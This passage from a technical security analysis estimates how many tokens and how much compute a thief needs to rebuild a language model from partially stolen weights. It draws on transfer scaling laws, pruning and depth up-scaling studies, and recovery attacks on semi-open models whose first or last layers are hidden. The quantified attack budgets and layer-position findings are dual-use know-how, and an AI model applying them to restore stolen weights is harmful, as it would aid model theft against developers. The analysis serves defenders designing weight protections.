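| 2 bits to restore, 1 bit learned per token | 2 | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.09% |
| 16 bits to restore, 1 bit learned per token | 16 | 112 billion | 4.7 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Compute-optimal ratio | 20 | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²² | 0.9% |
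| 2 bits to restore, 0.08 bits learned per token | 25 | 175 billion | 7.4 × 10²² | 1.2% |
| The original model's own ratio | 214 | 1.5 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ | 10% |

The top row is best read as an optimistic limit for someone with only ordinary text. A model that needs 1,000 exposures to a fact before storing it learns much less from each exposure than the fact contains. An attacker who can query the complete model may do better, particularly if the interface returns probabilities for many possible tokens instead of just the chosen one. Distillation scaling laws provide measurements for that case.

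### Effective data transferred

Both rules so far assume a value for the retained weights. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, developed a way to measure it, although they were studying a different problem. They trained some transformers on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first and Python afterwards. They then asked how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size needed to reach the same loss. This extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T, and they fitted it with

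D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used after pretraining, and N excludes the embeddings. The exponents are unrelated to those in the loss formula. For models pretrained on text, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. When half the pretraining data was code in other languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same.

In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of Python after pretraining. The pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times that much additional Python. (The fitted formula gives about 470 for the same case, so it is good to within a factor of two or so.)

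The same measure would work for a damaged model. Let D_F be the repair data and D_T the amount of from-scratch training that the retained weights replace. With joint training and an unchanged model size, the recovery ratio is

r = D_F / (D_F + D_T)

Hernandez and colleagues call its inverse the effective data multiplier. The developer trained the example model on 15 trillion tokens. Restoring its original loss with 140 billion tokens requires a multiplier of 107, which means each repair token must be as effective as 107 tokens of ordinary training.

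Their results give some reason to doubt that it would. Because α is small, ten times as much Python raises D_T by only about 50%, so the multiplier falls by a factor of 6.6. On the text-to-Python fit, a 70-billion-parameter model would reach a multiplier of 107 only with about 60 million characters or fewer, and 140 billion tokens is several thousand times more. The fit also covers only what they call the low-data regime, where the model has at most 10% of the data it needs to get close to its best possible performance. An attacker who wants an overtrained model's full performance may be far outside that regime.

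But the comparison makes the attacker's task look harder than it is, because a text model has to learn a new kind of data, while a thief's partial model already has 90% of a solution to the task it is being trained for. Larger models also transfer more, with a tenfold increase in N raising D_T by a factor of 2.4. The coefficients for a model with missing layers could be very different, and measuring them would require experiments that vary f and the amount of repair data.

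Hernandez and colleagues also found that, with plenty of Python data, their smallest models did worse after pretraining on text than when trained from scratch. They call this ossification, and suggest that the pretrained weights are a bad starting point that the model has trouble recovering from. They did not try to fix the problem by tuning, and note that large models could behave differently.

Later work separates the effects of pretraining and new data more clearly. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and trained each one further on small samples from five datasets, among them mathematics papers, company emails and the genome of a house cat. With P for the number of pretraining steps, the fitted loss is

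L = (A × P^−α + G) × D_F^−β + E

G is the transfer gap, the part of the penalty that pretraining can't remove. It ranged from 0.17 for the mathematics papers to 2.57 for an invented encyclopedia. By the final checkpoint, at 143,000 steps, the fitted pretraining term was less than a quarter of G for all five datasets, so more pretraining would have reduced the penalty only slightly. A missing block may act in a similar way. Training the retained layers further before the theft improves them, but it can't replace what the missing layers contributed.

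Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, come closer to the problem of missing layers. In over 450 runs, on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, they trained a base model on D₁ tokens and then trained it again on D₂. In some of these runs they first doubled the number of layers by stacking a copy of the model on top of itself, so half the layers in the larger model had never been trained for their position. They fitted the final loss with

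L = A × D₁^−α₁ × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

More first-stage training lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also makes the loss fall more slowly with D₂. This slowdown was greater when layers were added than when only the data changed. A model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters did better than a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch when D₂ was small. As D₂ increased, the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it, even though the comparison did not count the grown model's first-stage training.

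For an attacker with half the layers of an overtrained model, this suggests that a good start may not lead to full recovery with little compute. The analogy is imperfect, though. Liew and Kato's base model had learned to make predictions with its own last layer, and its layers had never worked as the lower half of a larger model. The attacker's layers come from a larger model that worked, so at least one set of weights for the missing layers would restore that model exactly.

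### Why the rules can fail

The token rules treat missing parameters as independent, but layers adapt to each other during training. A replacement layer has to produce vectors that the layers above can already use, or those layers have to change as well. For the same f, one gap of eight consecutive layers may be easier to fill than eight separate one-layer gaps, because consecutive replacements can use any representation between themselves and only have to match the old model at the two ends, while each separate replacement has to match it on both sides. But the separate gaps could instead be easier, because the intact layers between them keep the signal closer to normal, and the arithmetic can't determine which is the case.

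As f grows, the inputs to the retained layers differ more from those in the original training. At some point these layers also need substantial retraining, and the assumption that known weights need no tokens no longer holds. The recovery ratio could then rise faster than f. Experiments on pruned language models provide direct evidence on this, because they measure how loss falls with retraining at different pruning rates.

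The position of the gap also matters, because an error near the bottom changes the input to almost the whole model. The per-token formula accounts for position only through the extra compute needed to carry gradients down to the gap. At f = 0.1, a gap at the bottom takes 1.75 times as much compute per token as one at the top. The token rules all give the same number of tokens for either position. If language models behave at all like the A3C game agent, where the first layer needed almost three times as much joint retraining as the largest layer, position can change the number of tokens more than it changes the compute per token.

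In mixture-of-experts models, an estimate based only on f can understate the text needed for repair. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A missing expert's replacement learns only from the tokens that reach it. If a layer sends each token to 2 of 64 experts and spreads the tokens evenly, the replacement sees about 3% of the repair data. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter then takes 32 times as much text as it would if every token reached it, unless the attacker can select text that the layer sends to that expert.

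A repair also requires some training that doesn't shrink with the number of missing weights. Training runs usually begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, and end with a period in which it falls. Hernandez and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 batches, or about 1.6 billion tokens, and some of their runs on small datasets ended before the warm-up did. Filippova and colleagues used 1,500 batches, or about 790 million tokens. For a model of their size with 1% of its weights missing, the 20-token rule gives only 260 million tokens for the entire repair. An attacker could shorten the warm-up, but a new layer still needs a minimum number of updates to become useful. At very small f, the compute and data needed therefore probably level off rather than falling in proportion to the number of missing weights.

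## How loss recovers after a fraction of layers is removed

Arithmetic alone can only estimate the number of tokens needed for repair to within a factor of about 100. Most of the measurements that could narrow this range come from research on pruning, in which developers delete part of a trained model to make it smaller, then train the rest until it works well again. The pruned model resembles a stolen copy that lacks the same layers, and the pruning rate corresponds to the withheld fraction. However, pruners connect the layers on either side of the gap and retrain the shorter model, rather than replacing the missing layers.

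Depth pruning deletes whole layers, so it is the closest match for a theft that misses whole layers. Width pruning narrows every layer, and sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero throughout the model. Both are closer to a theft that misses part of every matrix.

### The P² Law

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Post-training after Model Pruning*, fitted a formula for the loss of a pruned model during its repair. They revised it for the conference version, *P² Law* (2025), which gave the formula its name. They used six open models, three from the Llama-3 series (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three from Qwen-2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion). For depth pruning they deleted the layers that changed their input least. Pruning rates ran from about 15% to 35%. They then retrained each model on SlimPajama, a public text collection, using 0.5 billion tokens for the three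 smallest models and 1 billion for the others. The law is

L = L₀ + ρ^γ × (1/N₀)^δ × (N_C/N₀^α + D_C/D^β + E)

where ρ is the pruning rate, N₀ the size of the original model in billions of parameters, and D the number of repair tokens in millions. The fitted values for depth-pruned Llama-3 models are:

| Term | Fitted values | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | measured for each model | Loss of the original model on the repair text |
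| ρ^γ | γ = 1.08 | Makes the damage grow with the pruning rate |
| (1/N₀)^δ | δ = 0.29 | Shrinks the damage for larger models |
| D_C/D^β | D_C = 5.94, β = 0.23 | The part that further training removes |
| N_C/N₀^α | N_C = 0.02, α = −1.57 | A part that training cannot remove, larger for larger models |
| E | 0.14 | A further constant part that training cannot remove |

The loss gap, L − L₀, is the damage that remains. Within the tested range, it grows slightly faster than the pruning rate, ρ. The gap is proportional to ρ^1.08, so doubling ρ with the same number of repair tokens multiplies it by about 2.1. For depth-pruned Qwen models, the exponent is 1.17 and the factor is 2.25.

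For an 8-billion-parameter Llama that has lost 24% of its parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens, the formula gives

0.24^1.08 × 8^−0.29 × (0.52 + 1.21 + 0.14) ≈ 0.22

This corresponds to a perplexity about 25% above the original's. The true damage may be a little larger, because part of the retraining may adapt the model to SlimPajama's style. L₀ is the original model's loss on SlimPajama, but Meta trained that model on a different mixture.

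### The tokens needed to close the last part of the gap

An attacker with a target in mind needs the formula the other way round. Write g for the loss gap they will accept, K for ρ^γ × (1/N₀)^δ, and c for the two parts that training cannot remove, N_C/N₀^α + E. Then

D = (D_C / (g/K − c))^(1/β)

The first billion tokens reduce the loss much more than the next billion. With β = 0.23, halving the part of the gap that responds to training takes 2^(1/β) = 2^4.35, or about 20 times as many tokens. Cutting it by a tenth takes 58% more tokens.

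The constant c makes this worse. However many tokens the attacker uses, the gap cannot fall below K × c, so as the target approaches this floor the number of tokens goes to infinity. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama the law gives:

| Parameters removed | Tokens for a gap of 0.2 | Tokens for 0.15 | Tokens for 0.1 | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.12 billion | 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 0.05 |
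| 24% | 1.9 billion | 19 billion | 3 trillion | 0.08 |
| 33% | 32 billion | 1 trillion | out of reach | 0.11 |

A gap of 0.1 still means a perplexity 10.5% above the original model's. The experiments stopped at 1 billion tokens, so most of these entries are extrapolations, accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The floor is also uncertain. The published value of N_C has only one significant digit, and rounding alone could move the floor by about a fifth either way.

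A floor makes sense for a pruned model, since a model with fewer parameters should end up somewhat worse. It shouldn't apply to a thief who trains replacements for the missing layers, because the repaired model is as large as the original. Setting c to zero crudely adapts the law to theft. Reaching a gap of 0.1 then takes about 0.7 billion tokens with 16% missing, 4.6 billion with 24% and 20 billion with 33%. For a gap of 0.05, the figures are 14, 94 and 420 billion. The rule of 20 tokens per missing parameter gives 26, 38 and 53 billion, which is more than these estimates for a gap of 0.1 but less than those for a gap of 0.05 when 24% or 33% is missing.

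Without the constant, the tokens needed for a fixed gap grow as ρ to the power 1.08/0.23, or about 4.7. Doubling the missing fraction would then multiply the tokens by 26, whereas the simple rule only doubles them. This is the clearest sign so far that the recovery ratio could rise much faster than f.

How much faster depends heavily on β, which the data do not determine well. Chen and colleagues also tried two shorter formulas, each omitting one of the factors that involve model size. These fitted less well and gave β values of 0.30 and 0.47. If β is 0.47, doubling the missing fraction multiplies the tokens needed by about 5, and halving the gap takes about 4 times as many tokens instead of 20. Runs of 100 billion tokens on the same pruned models would settle the question, since the formulas' predictions differ widely at that length.

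### Extrapolating to larger models

Chen and colleagues tested how well the law predicts data it was not fitted to. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The figures for depth pruning were:

| Fitted on | Used to predict | R² for Llama-3 | R² for Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 80% of each run | Last 20% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
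| Lower pruning rates | Highest pruning rate | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Two smaller models | Largest model | −0.54 | −0.88 |

The law works well for pruning rates, at least from about 25% to 33%. The test on run length is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only extends the longest runs from 0.8 to 1 billion tokens. The law fails across model sizes, even though the largest model is only two to three times the size of the next one. The 2024 version of the paper had called extrapolation to larger models reliable. The predicted curves still had roughly the right slope, so the law can give a rough idea of when further training stops helping much, but not of how much damage will remain.

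For a model with 70 billion parameters and a tenth of them missing, the law predicts that loss will stay at least about 0.39 above the original's however long the repair continues, which means a perplexity 47% higher. This prediction is almost certainly wrong, because the term that sets this floor grows as N₀ to the power 1.57 and the law was fitted to only three models, of between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

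The failure also affects one of the paper's main findings, that larger models need less data to recover. Their loss curves flatten sooner, but a curve also flattens as it approaches its floor, and the fitted law gives larger models a higher floor. With a quarter of the layers removed and 1 billion tokens of repair, the law predicts that a 1-billion-parameter model will be 0.31 above its original loss and an 8-billion-parameter model 0.23 above. With unlimited tokens, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.08. The larger model therefore approaches its floor sooner, but this doesn't show that it needs less data to return to its original loss.

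Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, switched off attention heads in models of different sizes. For comparable damage, the rest of a small model compensated for most of it, while in larger models most of the damage reached the output. They measured only how the remaining parts respond to damage, so retraining might still repair a large model quickly. But an attacker who practised on small models could easily underestimate the damage to a large one.

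### Removing half the model or more

The P² experiments stop at a third. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, went from 50% to 81%, using the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained this model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it, and retrained the result on another 50 billion. For comparison they trained models of the pruned shape from random weights, on either 50 or 250 billion tokens. These are the perplexities on a standard set of Wikipedia articles at a pruning rate of 50%, where lower is better:

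| What they removed | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Width of every layer | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| Individual weights | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |

These numbers give a rough recovery ratio. If the logarithm of perplexity falls steadily with the logarithm of the token count, a model trained from scratch would reach 9.41 after about 170 billion tokens. The pruned model, with half its layers removed by the Minitron method, took 50 billion, so the ratio is about 0.3. It is about 0.25 for width pruning with Minitron's counterpart method and below 0.2 for removing individual weights with a method called Wanda. These ratios show how much training the surviving weights replace in reaching a target less demanding than the unpruned model's performance, so they don't apply to full recovery.

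The ratio gets worse as more of the model goes missing. With 81% removed, the pruned models did about as well as those trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens, and slightly worse on some tests. The depth-pruned model at this rate keeps only 2 of its 32 layers, and embeddings make up much of the rest of the pruned model. An attacker missing a similar share would get very little from the stolen layers. This is relevant to the split networks described by Long and colleagues, where a participant with one pipeline stage lacks at least 90% of the model.

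The head start over training from scratch also shrinks as training continues. Xu and colleagues saw this when they retrained half-size models on 10 to 500 billion tokens, and Liew and Kato found the same pattern when they enlarged trained models. The stolen weights therefore save the smallest share of the work when the target is strict, because meeting it takes a long repair.

Repair seems to need much more data once more than around half of the parameters are removed. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that 5% of the repair data was enough to match training on all of it when less than half of the language model's parameters were missing. Above half, the repair needed the full dataset. The paper's explanation is that a lightly pruned model still has most of its knowledge, while a heavily pruned one has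 to relearn much of it.

### Repair with the original model as teacher

The repairs on record that needed the least training use distillation, with the unpruned model as the teacher. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) pruned Nemotron-4 15B, an NVIDIA model with 15.6 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. They called the pruned models Minitron.

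Recovery was uneven in one short Minitron experiment that removed 16 of a model's 32 layers. The KL divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, fell from 8.35 before retraining to 0.49 after 1.8 billion tokens. That is a 94% reduction using about 0.02% of the tokens in the original training run. For a new model of similar size, trained the same way from random weights, the divergence only fell from 12.27 to 2.34. The remaining 0.49 is still a substantial difference, and the final Minitron models trained for about 50 times as long.

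The 8-billion-parameter Minitron took 94 billion tokens to retrain. It scored 63.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 66.6% for the original model. Guessing would score 25%, so it kept 93% of the original's margin over guessing. The retraining took about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations, including the teacher's forward passes. That is about 1% of the compute used to train the original and 4% of the compute used for Nemotron-3 8B, an older model of the same size that scored 54.7%. A smaller Minitron, made by pruning the 8-billion-parameter one again, took another 94 billion tokens and scored 58.6%.

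Sheared LLaMA is an earlier pruning method whose repair uses ordinary text. *TraceNAS* (2026) compares it with two successors, DarwinLM and TraceNAS itself, on a Llama 2 model cut from 6.7 to 2.7 billion parameters. The table adds the two Minitron models:

| Repaired model | Parameters removed | Repair tokens | Original's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B | 47% | 94 billion | 66.6 (MMLU) | 63.8 |
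| Minitron 4B | 73% | 188 billion in two steps | 66.6 (MMLU) | 58.6 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 60% | 50 billion | 70.2 (average of 8 tests) | 62.6 |
| DarwinLM | 60% | 10 billion | 70.2 (average of 8 tests) | 62.6 |
| TraceNAS, short repair | 60% | 10 billion | 70.2 (average of 8 tests) | 60.7 |
| TraceNAS, medium repair | 60% | 20 billion | 70.2 (average of 8 tests) | 62.8 |
| TraceNAS, long repair | 60% | 50 billion | 70.2 (average of 8 tests) | 63.1 |

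Going from 10 to 20 billion tokens raised the TraceNAS average by 2.1 points. The next 30 billion added only 0.3 and left the model 7 points below the original. Recovery slowed in the same way in the P² Law, although TraceNAS used a different model and a much higher pruning rate. DarwinLM matched Sheared LLaMA with a fifth of the repair tokens, so the published token budgets depend on the method as well as the damage.

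Much less compute and data can restore most of a model's performance when the damage is light. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and trained them on answers written by the unpruned versions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a single graphics processor, recovered about 91% of its score on multiple-choice tests but much less of its performance in mathematics and programming. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, repaired models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with 1 million tokens and found that training longer on an even mixture of data worked at least as well as planning the mixture carefully.

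### Inserting new layers into a trained model

Pruning experiments never test the step in which a thief replaces the missing layers with new ones. The nearest evidence comes from depth up-scaling, in which developers insert extra layers into a trained model and then train it further.

The simplest method is to stack two copies of the same model, as Liew and Kato did. The first layer of the upper copy then receives the output of the lower copy's last layer, a kind of vector it has never received before. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) reduces this mismatch by dropping some layers from the top of the lower copy and some from the bottom of the upper one, so that the two layers that meet were closer together in the original. The enlarged model did worse than the original at first but recovered rapidly with further training. A stolen model with a missing block has a similar mismatch where the remaining layers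 meet. SOLAR's recovery and the fast early recovery of the pruned Nemotron model suggest that the mismatch itself is quick to repair.

Well-chosen starting weights for the new layers can avoid most of the initial damage. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) reviews methods that copy a neighbouring layer, average two neighbours, or set the new layer's output matrices to zero. With zeros, the residual connections carry the layer's input through unchanged, so the enlarged model starts with the same predictions as the old one. *LESA* (2025) trains a small network to predict a layer's weights from those of the layers around it, and models enlarged this way learn faster than models with copied layers. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) copied layers from the middle of an 8-billion-parameter model to make one with 48 layers. Before any further training, the deeper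 model scored about as well as the original.

These results make recovery look easier than it would be after a theft, because the developers still had all the original layers and the new ones only had to avoid disrupting them. In a stolen model with missing layers, the new layers have to replace computation that no remaining layer does. If neighbouring layers predict a missing one well, a thief could need fewer tokens early in retraining, but LESA and similar papers measure how well an enlarged model learns, not how closely a predicted layer matches a real layer that was removed.

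### How pruning differs from theft

Pruning results overstate how well a stolen model with missing layers would recover, because pruners remove the layers that matter least, while a thief lacks whichever layers the transfer or the defender left out. The size of the overstatement depends on the fraction missing. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares removing selected layers with removing random ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers removed, random removal did nearly as well as careful selection after retraining. With half removed, the best selection method scored 42.2, the usual method of removing the layers that change their input least scored 31.2, and random removal scored 20.5. A defender who deliberately withheld the most important layers could do more damage than random removal does.

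Because a pruned model stays smaller than the original, full recovery looks harder than it would be for a thief who adds new layers. The floor in the P² Law partly reflects missing capacity that those layers would restore. But pruning also makes the early stages of recovery look less demanding than they would be for the thief. Every weight in a pruned model has already been trained, whereas the thief's new layers start with random or borrowed values and need enough data to become useful. Each token also takes less compute in a smaller model, about half as much with half the parameters gone.

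This second bias hardly matters for a loose target. If a model with a quarter of its layers deleted is good enough after 1 billion tokens of repair, a thief who never had those layers can do the same repair. The pruning result is then an upper limit on the compute and data the thief needs, provided the missing layers are no more important than the ones the pruner chose. Pruning gives no such limit for recovering the original loss, because a smaller model may never reach it.

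Pruning results that rely on the original model as a teacher overstate how much someone without that model could recover. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned the 15-billion-parameter model to 4 billion and retrained it in two ways with equal compute. After training on 150 billion tokens of ordinary text, it scored 24.6% on MMLU, no better than guessing. With the original as teacher, it scored 37.8% after only 100 billion tokens, the number being lower because running the teacher also takes compute. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the difference was only 0.2 points, so how much a teacher helps depends a lot on what the attacker wants to recover. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) also trains on the teacher's full probabilities for each token, which is more than a thief would normally get from a paid interface.

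Muralidharan and colleagues also had the original model's curated training data, and they got better results by pruning in two steps than by cutting to the final size at once. A thief usually has neither advantage, so the Minitron budgets are too low as estimates for theft. The runs by Chen and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used public text and no teacher, which makes them better guides to what a thief with only partial weights would face. Their main weakness is that neither group had to retrain the missing layers. Experiments on models whose developers keep some layers hidden do involve this retraining.

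## Which layers are hidden: experiments on partly released language models

In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang and colleagues call a model semi-open when customers hold some of its layers and the rest stay in secure hardware. Developers want to hide as few layers as possible, because secure hardware is slow and customers can only fine-tune the layers they hold. On Llama 2 7B, hiding five layers instead of one lowered the accuracy customers could reach on a mathematics test from 29% to 21%.

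Huang and colleagues' method for choosing which layers to hide, called SCARA in October 2024 and SOLID when it was published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, hides only the first layer or two. They tested it by attacking semi-open models, which produced the most direct measurements of what someone can regain when a known share of a language model's weights is missing. However, the attacks used very little compute, which limits what can be concluded from the ones that failed.

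### The recovery attack

The simulated attacker has the queries and vectors available to any buyer of a semi-open model, and also knows the structure of the hidden layers. The attacker collects the model's answers to many prompts, fills the gap with randomly initialised layers of the right shape, and trains. Huang and colleagues tried three training methods. Joint training and frozen training work as in the 2018 experiments, except that the training text is the model's own answers. In block training, the attacker trains the replacement layers on their own to reproduce the hidden layers' output vectors.

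The standard attack used 51,000 prompts, half from practice questions for MMLU and half from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Joint and frozen training made three passes through this set for Llama 2 70B and five for the smaller models, which were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). At up to 512 tokens per example, that is at most 78 million tokens for the largest model and 131 million for each of the others.

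A replica's overall score is its result on each benchmark as a percentage of the original model's, averaged over 16 benchmarks. A replica that has learned nothing still scores between 22% and 26% by guessing. Attackers' replicas scored in the same range when every layer was hidden and the whole model had to be trained from random weights.

### First layers compared with last layers

The clearest comparison hides two of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers, or 2.5%, either at the beginning or at the end. After joint training the replicas scored:

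| Test | Original | First 2 layers hidden | Last 2 layers hidden | All 80 layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 82.2 | 25.8 | 79.5 | 26.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.1 | 23.2 | 63.6 | 23.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 75.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 73.5 | 0.0 | 52.7 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
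| HumanEval (programming) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| Average share of original's score | 100% | 21.7% | 74.9% | 22.6% |

When the first two layers were missing, the other 78 gave the attacker no benefit at this budget. When the last two were missing instead, the replica regained about two thirds of the original's margin over guessing. It matched the original on MMLU, probably helped by the MMLU practice questions in the attack data, but regained only about half of the original's performance in mathematics and programming.

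The training procedure made almost no difference. With the first two layers hidden, joint, frozen and block training scored 21.9%, 22.6% and 22.4%. With only the last layer hidden, they scored 77.9%, 78.1% and 77.4%.

The failure of block training on the first layers is surprising because it gives the attacker all 8,192 numbers in the vector for each token, while ordinary training gives only one correct answer, the next token. Block training also made 30 passes through the data. It may have failed because it minimises the average squared error over the whole vector, so a replacement could get most of the numbers nearly right and still miss small differences that later layers depend on. The attack may also have been poorly tuned. Measuring the error in the vectors after training would help distinguish between these explanations.

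### Where the transition lies

Huang and colleagues then moved the hidden part through each model, one layer at a time in the 7-billion-parameter models and two at a time in the smaller ones. They found a transition layer in most models. Attackers who lacked a layer before it performed close to guessing, while those who lacked a later one recovered much more of the model's performance.

| Model | Number of layers | Where attacks begin to work |
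|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Around the 14th layer |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | Around the 24th layer |
| Phi-2 | 32 | After the first two layers |
| Phi-1.5 | 24 | After the first two layers |
| OPT-350M | 24 | No clear transition; the middle layers are the hardest to replace |

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and are nearly the same size, but their transitions are ten layers apart. An attacker who lacks only the 20th layer could restore Llama 2 7B fairly well but would get almost nothing from Mistral 7B. In four of the five models, the early layers are the hardest to replace, much as the first layer was in the A3C game agent. The depth of the transition, however, has to be measured for each model.

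The transition also depends on how much data the attacker has. It marks the point where about 130 million tokens become enough to restore the model, and an attacker with more data might also succeed when earlier layers are hidden.

### The argument for a transition layer

A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation, which is that small errors in an early layer grow until they drown out everything else. It concerns a simplified transformer in which each layer computes

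φ(X) = X + AX

Each row of X is one token's vector. Each row of the attention matrix A contains positive weights that add up to 1, so AX replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors.

The proof splits X into a common part, which is the same for every token, and the differences between tokens. Averaging leaves the common part unchanged, so X + AX doubles it. Averaging shrinks the differences to at most β times their size, where β is below 1 and depends on how large the weights can be. Each layer therefore multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, which is less than 2.

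Suppose the model has L layers and the attacker's imperfect replacement is at layer αL, so α = 0.25 means a quarter of the way up. The replacement's error almost always adds something to the common part, and each of the remaining (1 − α)L layers doubles it. The differences, meanwhile, have grown by at most (1 + β)^L over the whole model. Their size relative to the common part is then at most a constant times

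((1 + β) / 2^(1−α))^L

If the expression in the outer brackets is below 1, this goes to zero as the model gets deeper. All tokens end up with the same vector, and the output no longer depends on the individual words. That happens when

α < α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

For β = 0.5, α* is about 0.415, or roughly the 13th layer of 32. For a hidden layer above α*, the theorem shows only that some models avoid the collapse on some inputs, whatever replacement the attacker uses.

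The argument suggests why early errors could matter more, but it only weakly supports the measured pattern. The simplified model is infinitely deep and has no feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a standard layer's weights. At infinite depth even a tiny error causes a collapse, whereas a real model with 32 layers can tolerate small errors. The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how much data an attacker needs to make the error small enough.

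More fundamentally, the theorem does not explain why a replica fails where the original works. The common part doubles at every layer of the original model too, so by the same arithmetic the original's output would collapse on any input whose common part is not exactly zero. The proof also assumes that the eigenvectors of A are orthogonal, which is generally false for attention matrices. The evidence that early layers are harder to replace comes from the experiments.

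### The effect of the number of hidden layers

Huang and colleagues first hid a single attention matrix in the first layer, then more matrices, and then more layers. On Llama 2 7B, attackers regained about 85% of the original model's score with only that first matrix hidden, which is about 0.25% of the weights. With the whole first layer hidden, about 3% of the weights, they regained 22%. Hiding more of the weights, up to 100%, made no further difference.

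The threshold varied between models. Mistral 7B reached it with about 100 million parameters hidden, which is less than one layer, while Phi-1.5 reached it with 7% of its weights hidden. The threshold also varied between abilities. In Llama 2 7B, hiding 1% of the weights was enough to stop attackers from restoring its mathematical ability, but protecting common-sense reasoning required hiding 3%.

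Scores cannot fall much below guessing, so the flat stretch from 3% to 100% does not show that a model with one missing layer takes as much work to restore as a model with none of its weights. If one repair needed ten times the budget and another needed ten thousand times, both would score about 22% here.

Recovery declined more gradually as layers were hidden at the top of the model. Hiding the top two layers of Llama 2 70B instead of only the top one lowered average recovery from 77.9% to 74.9%. Recovery in mathematics fell much more, from 80% to 52% of the original model's GSM8K score. The next measurement comes from a design that hides everything after the sixth layer, or 92.5% of the model, and adds noise to the output. Attackers recovered 21.8% against that design.

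These experiments do not cover intermediate cases, such as a thief whose download stopped after three quarters of the layers, leaving f = 0.25 with the early layers intact. Running the same attack with the last 10%, 25% and 50% of the layers hidden would fill this gap. For now, the only firm comparison is at f = 0.025, where the position of the hidden layers alone determined whether the attack recovered none or most of the model's average performance.

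### Whether a larger budget would break the protection

One experiment increased the attack data for Llama 2 7B about tenfold, adding medical questions, programming discussions, mathematics problems and answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Attack examples | First layer hidden | Last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 25.3% | 86.5% |
| 100,000 | 25.3% | 89.1% |
| 200,000 | 25.2% | 91.3% |
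| 300,000 | 25.5% | 94.5% |
| 500,000 | 25.8% | 96.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that adding data does not easily defeat the protection. That is true for the range they tested, but a well-funded attacker could use far more data. Five passes through their largest set come to at most 1.3 billion tokens, or about 6 for each of the 200 million parameters in the hidden layer. The standard set gives 0.65 tokens per hidden parameter. For Llama 2 70B with two hidden layers, the standard set gives about 0.045, less than 1/400 of the 20 tokens per missing parameter in the simplest estimate.

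The largest attack used at most 5.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 0.06% of the compute Meta used to train the model and 0.9% of a compute-optimal training run at the same size. The failed attacks are therefore equally consistent with recovery ratios of 2% and 50% for a missing first layer.

The successful attacks are more informative because they put an upper limit on the compute needed. An attacker who lacked the last layer recovered 97% of the original model's average score with 0.06% of its training compute and far fewer than 20 tokens per missing parameter. That score is a lenient target, and the attacker needed the complete model's answers to reach it. Still, the result suggests that the 20-token rule can greatly overstate the data needed to replace a late layer.

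An attacker could also improve on the methods. Joint and frozen training used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is typical for fine-tuning a working model but low for layers that start from random values. A higher rate alone may not be enough, since block training used one 7.5 times as high and still failed on the first layers. The starting weights that developers use in depth up-scaling, such as copies of a neighbouring layer, might work better than random values.

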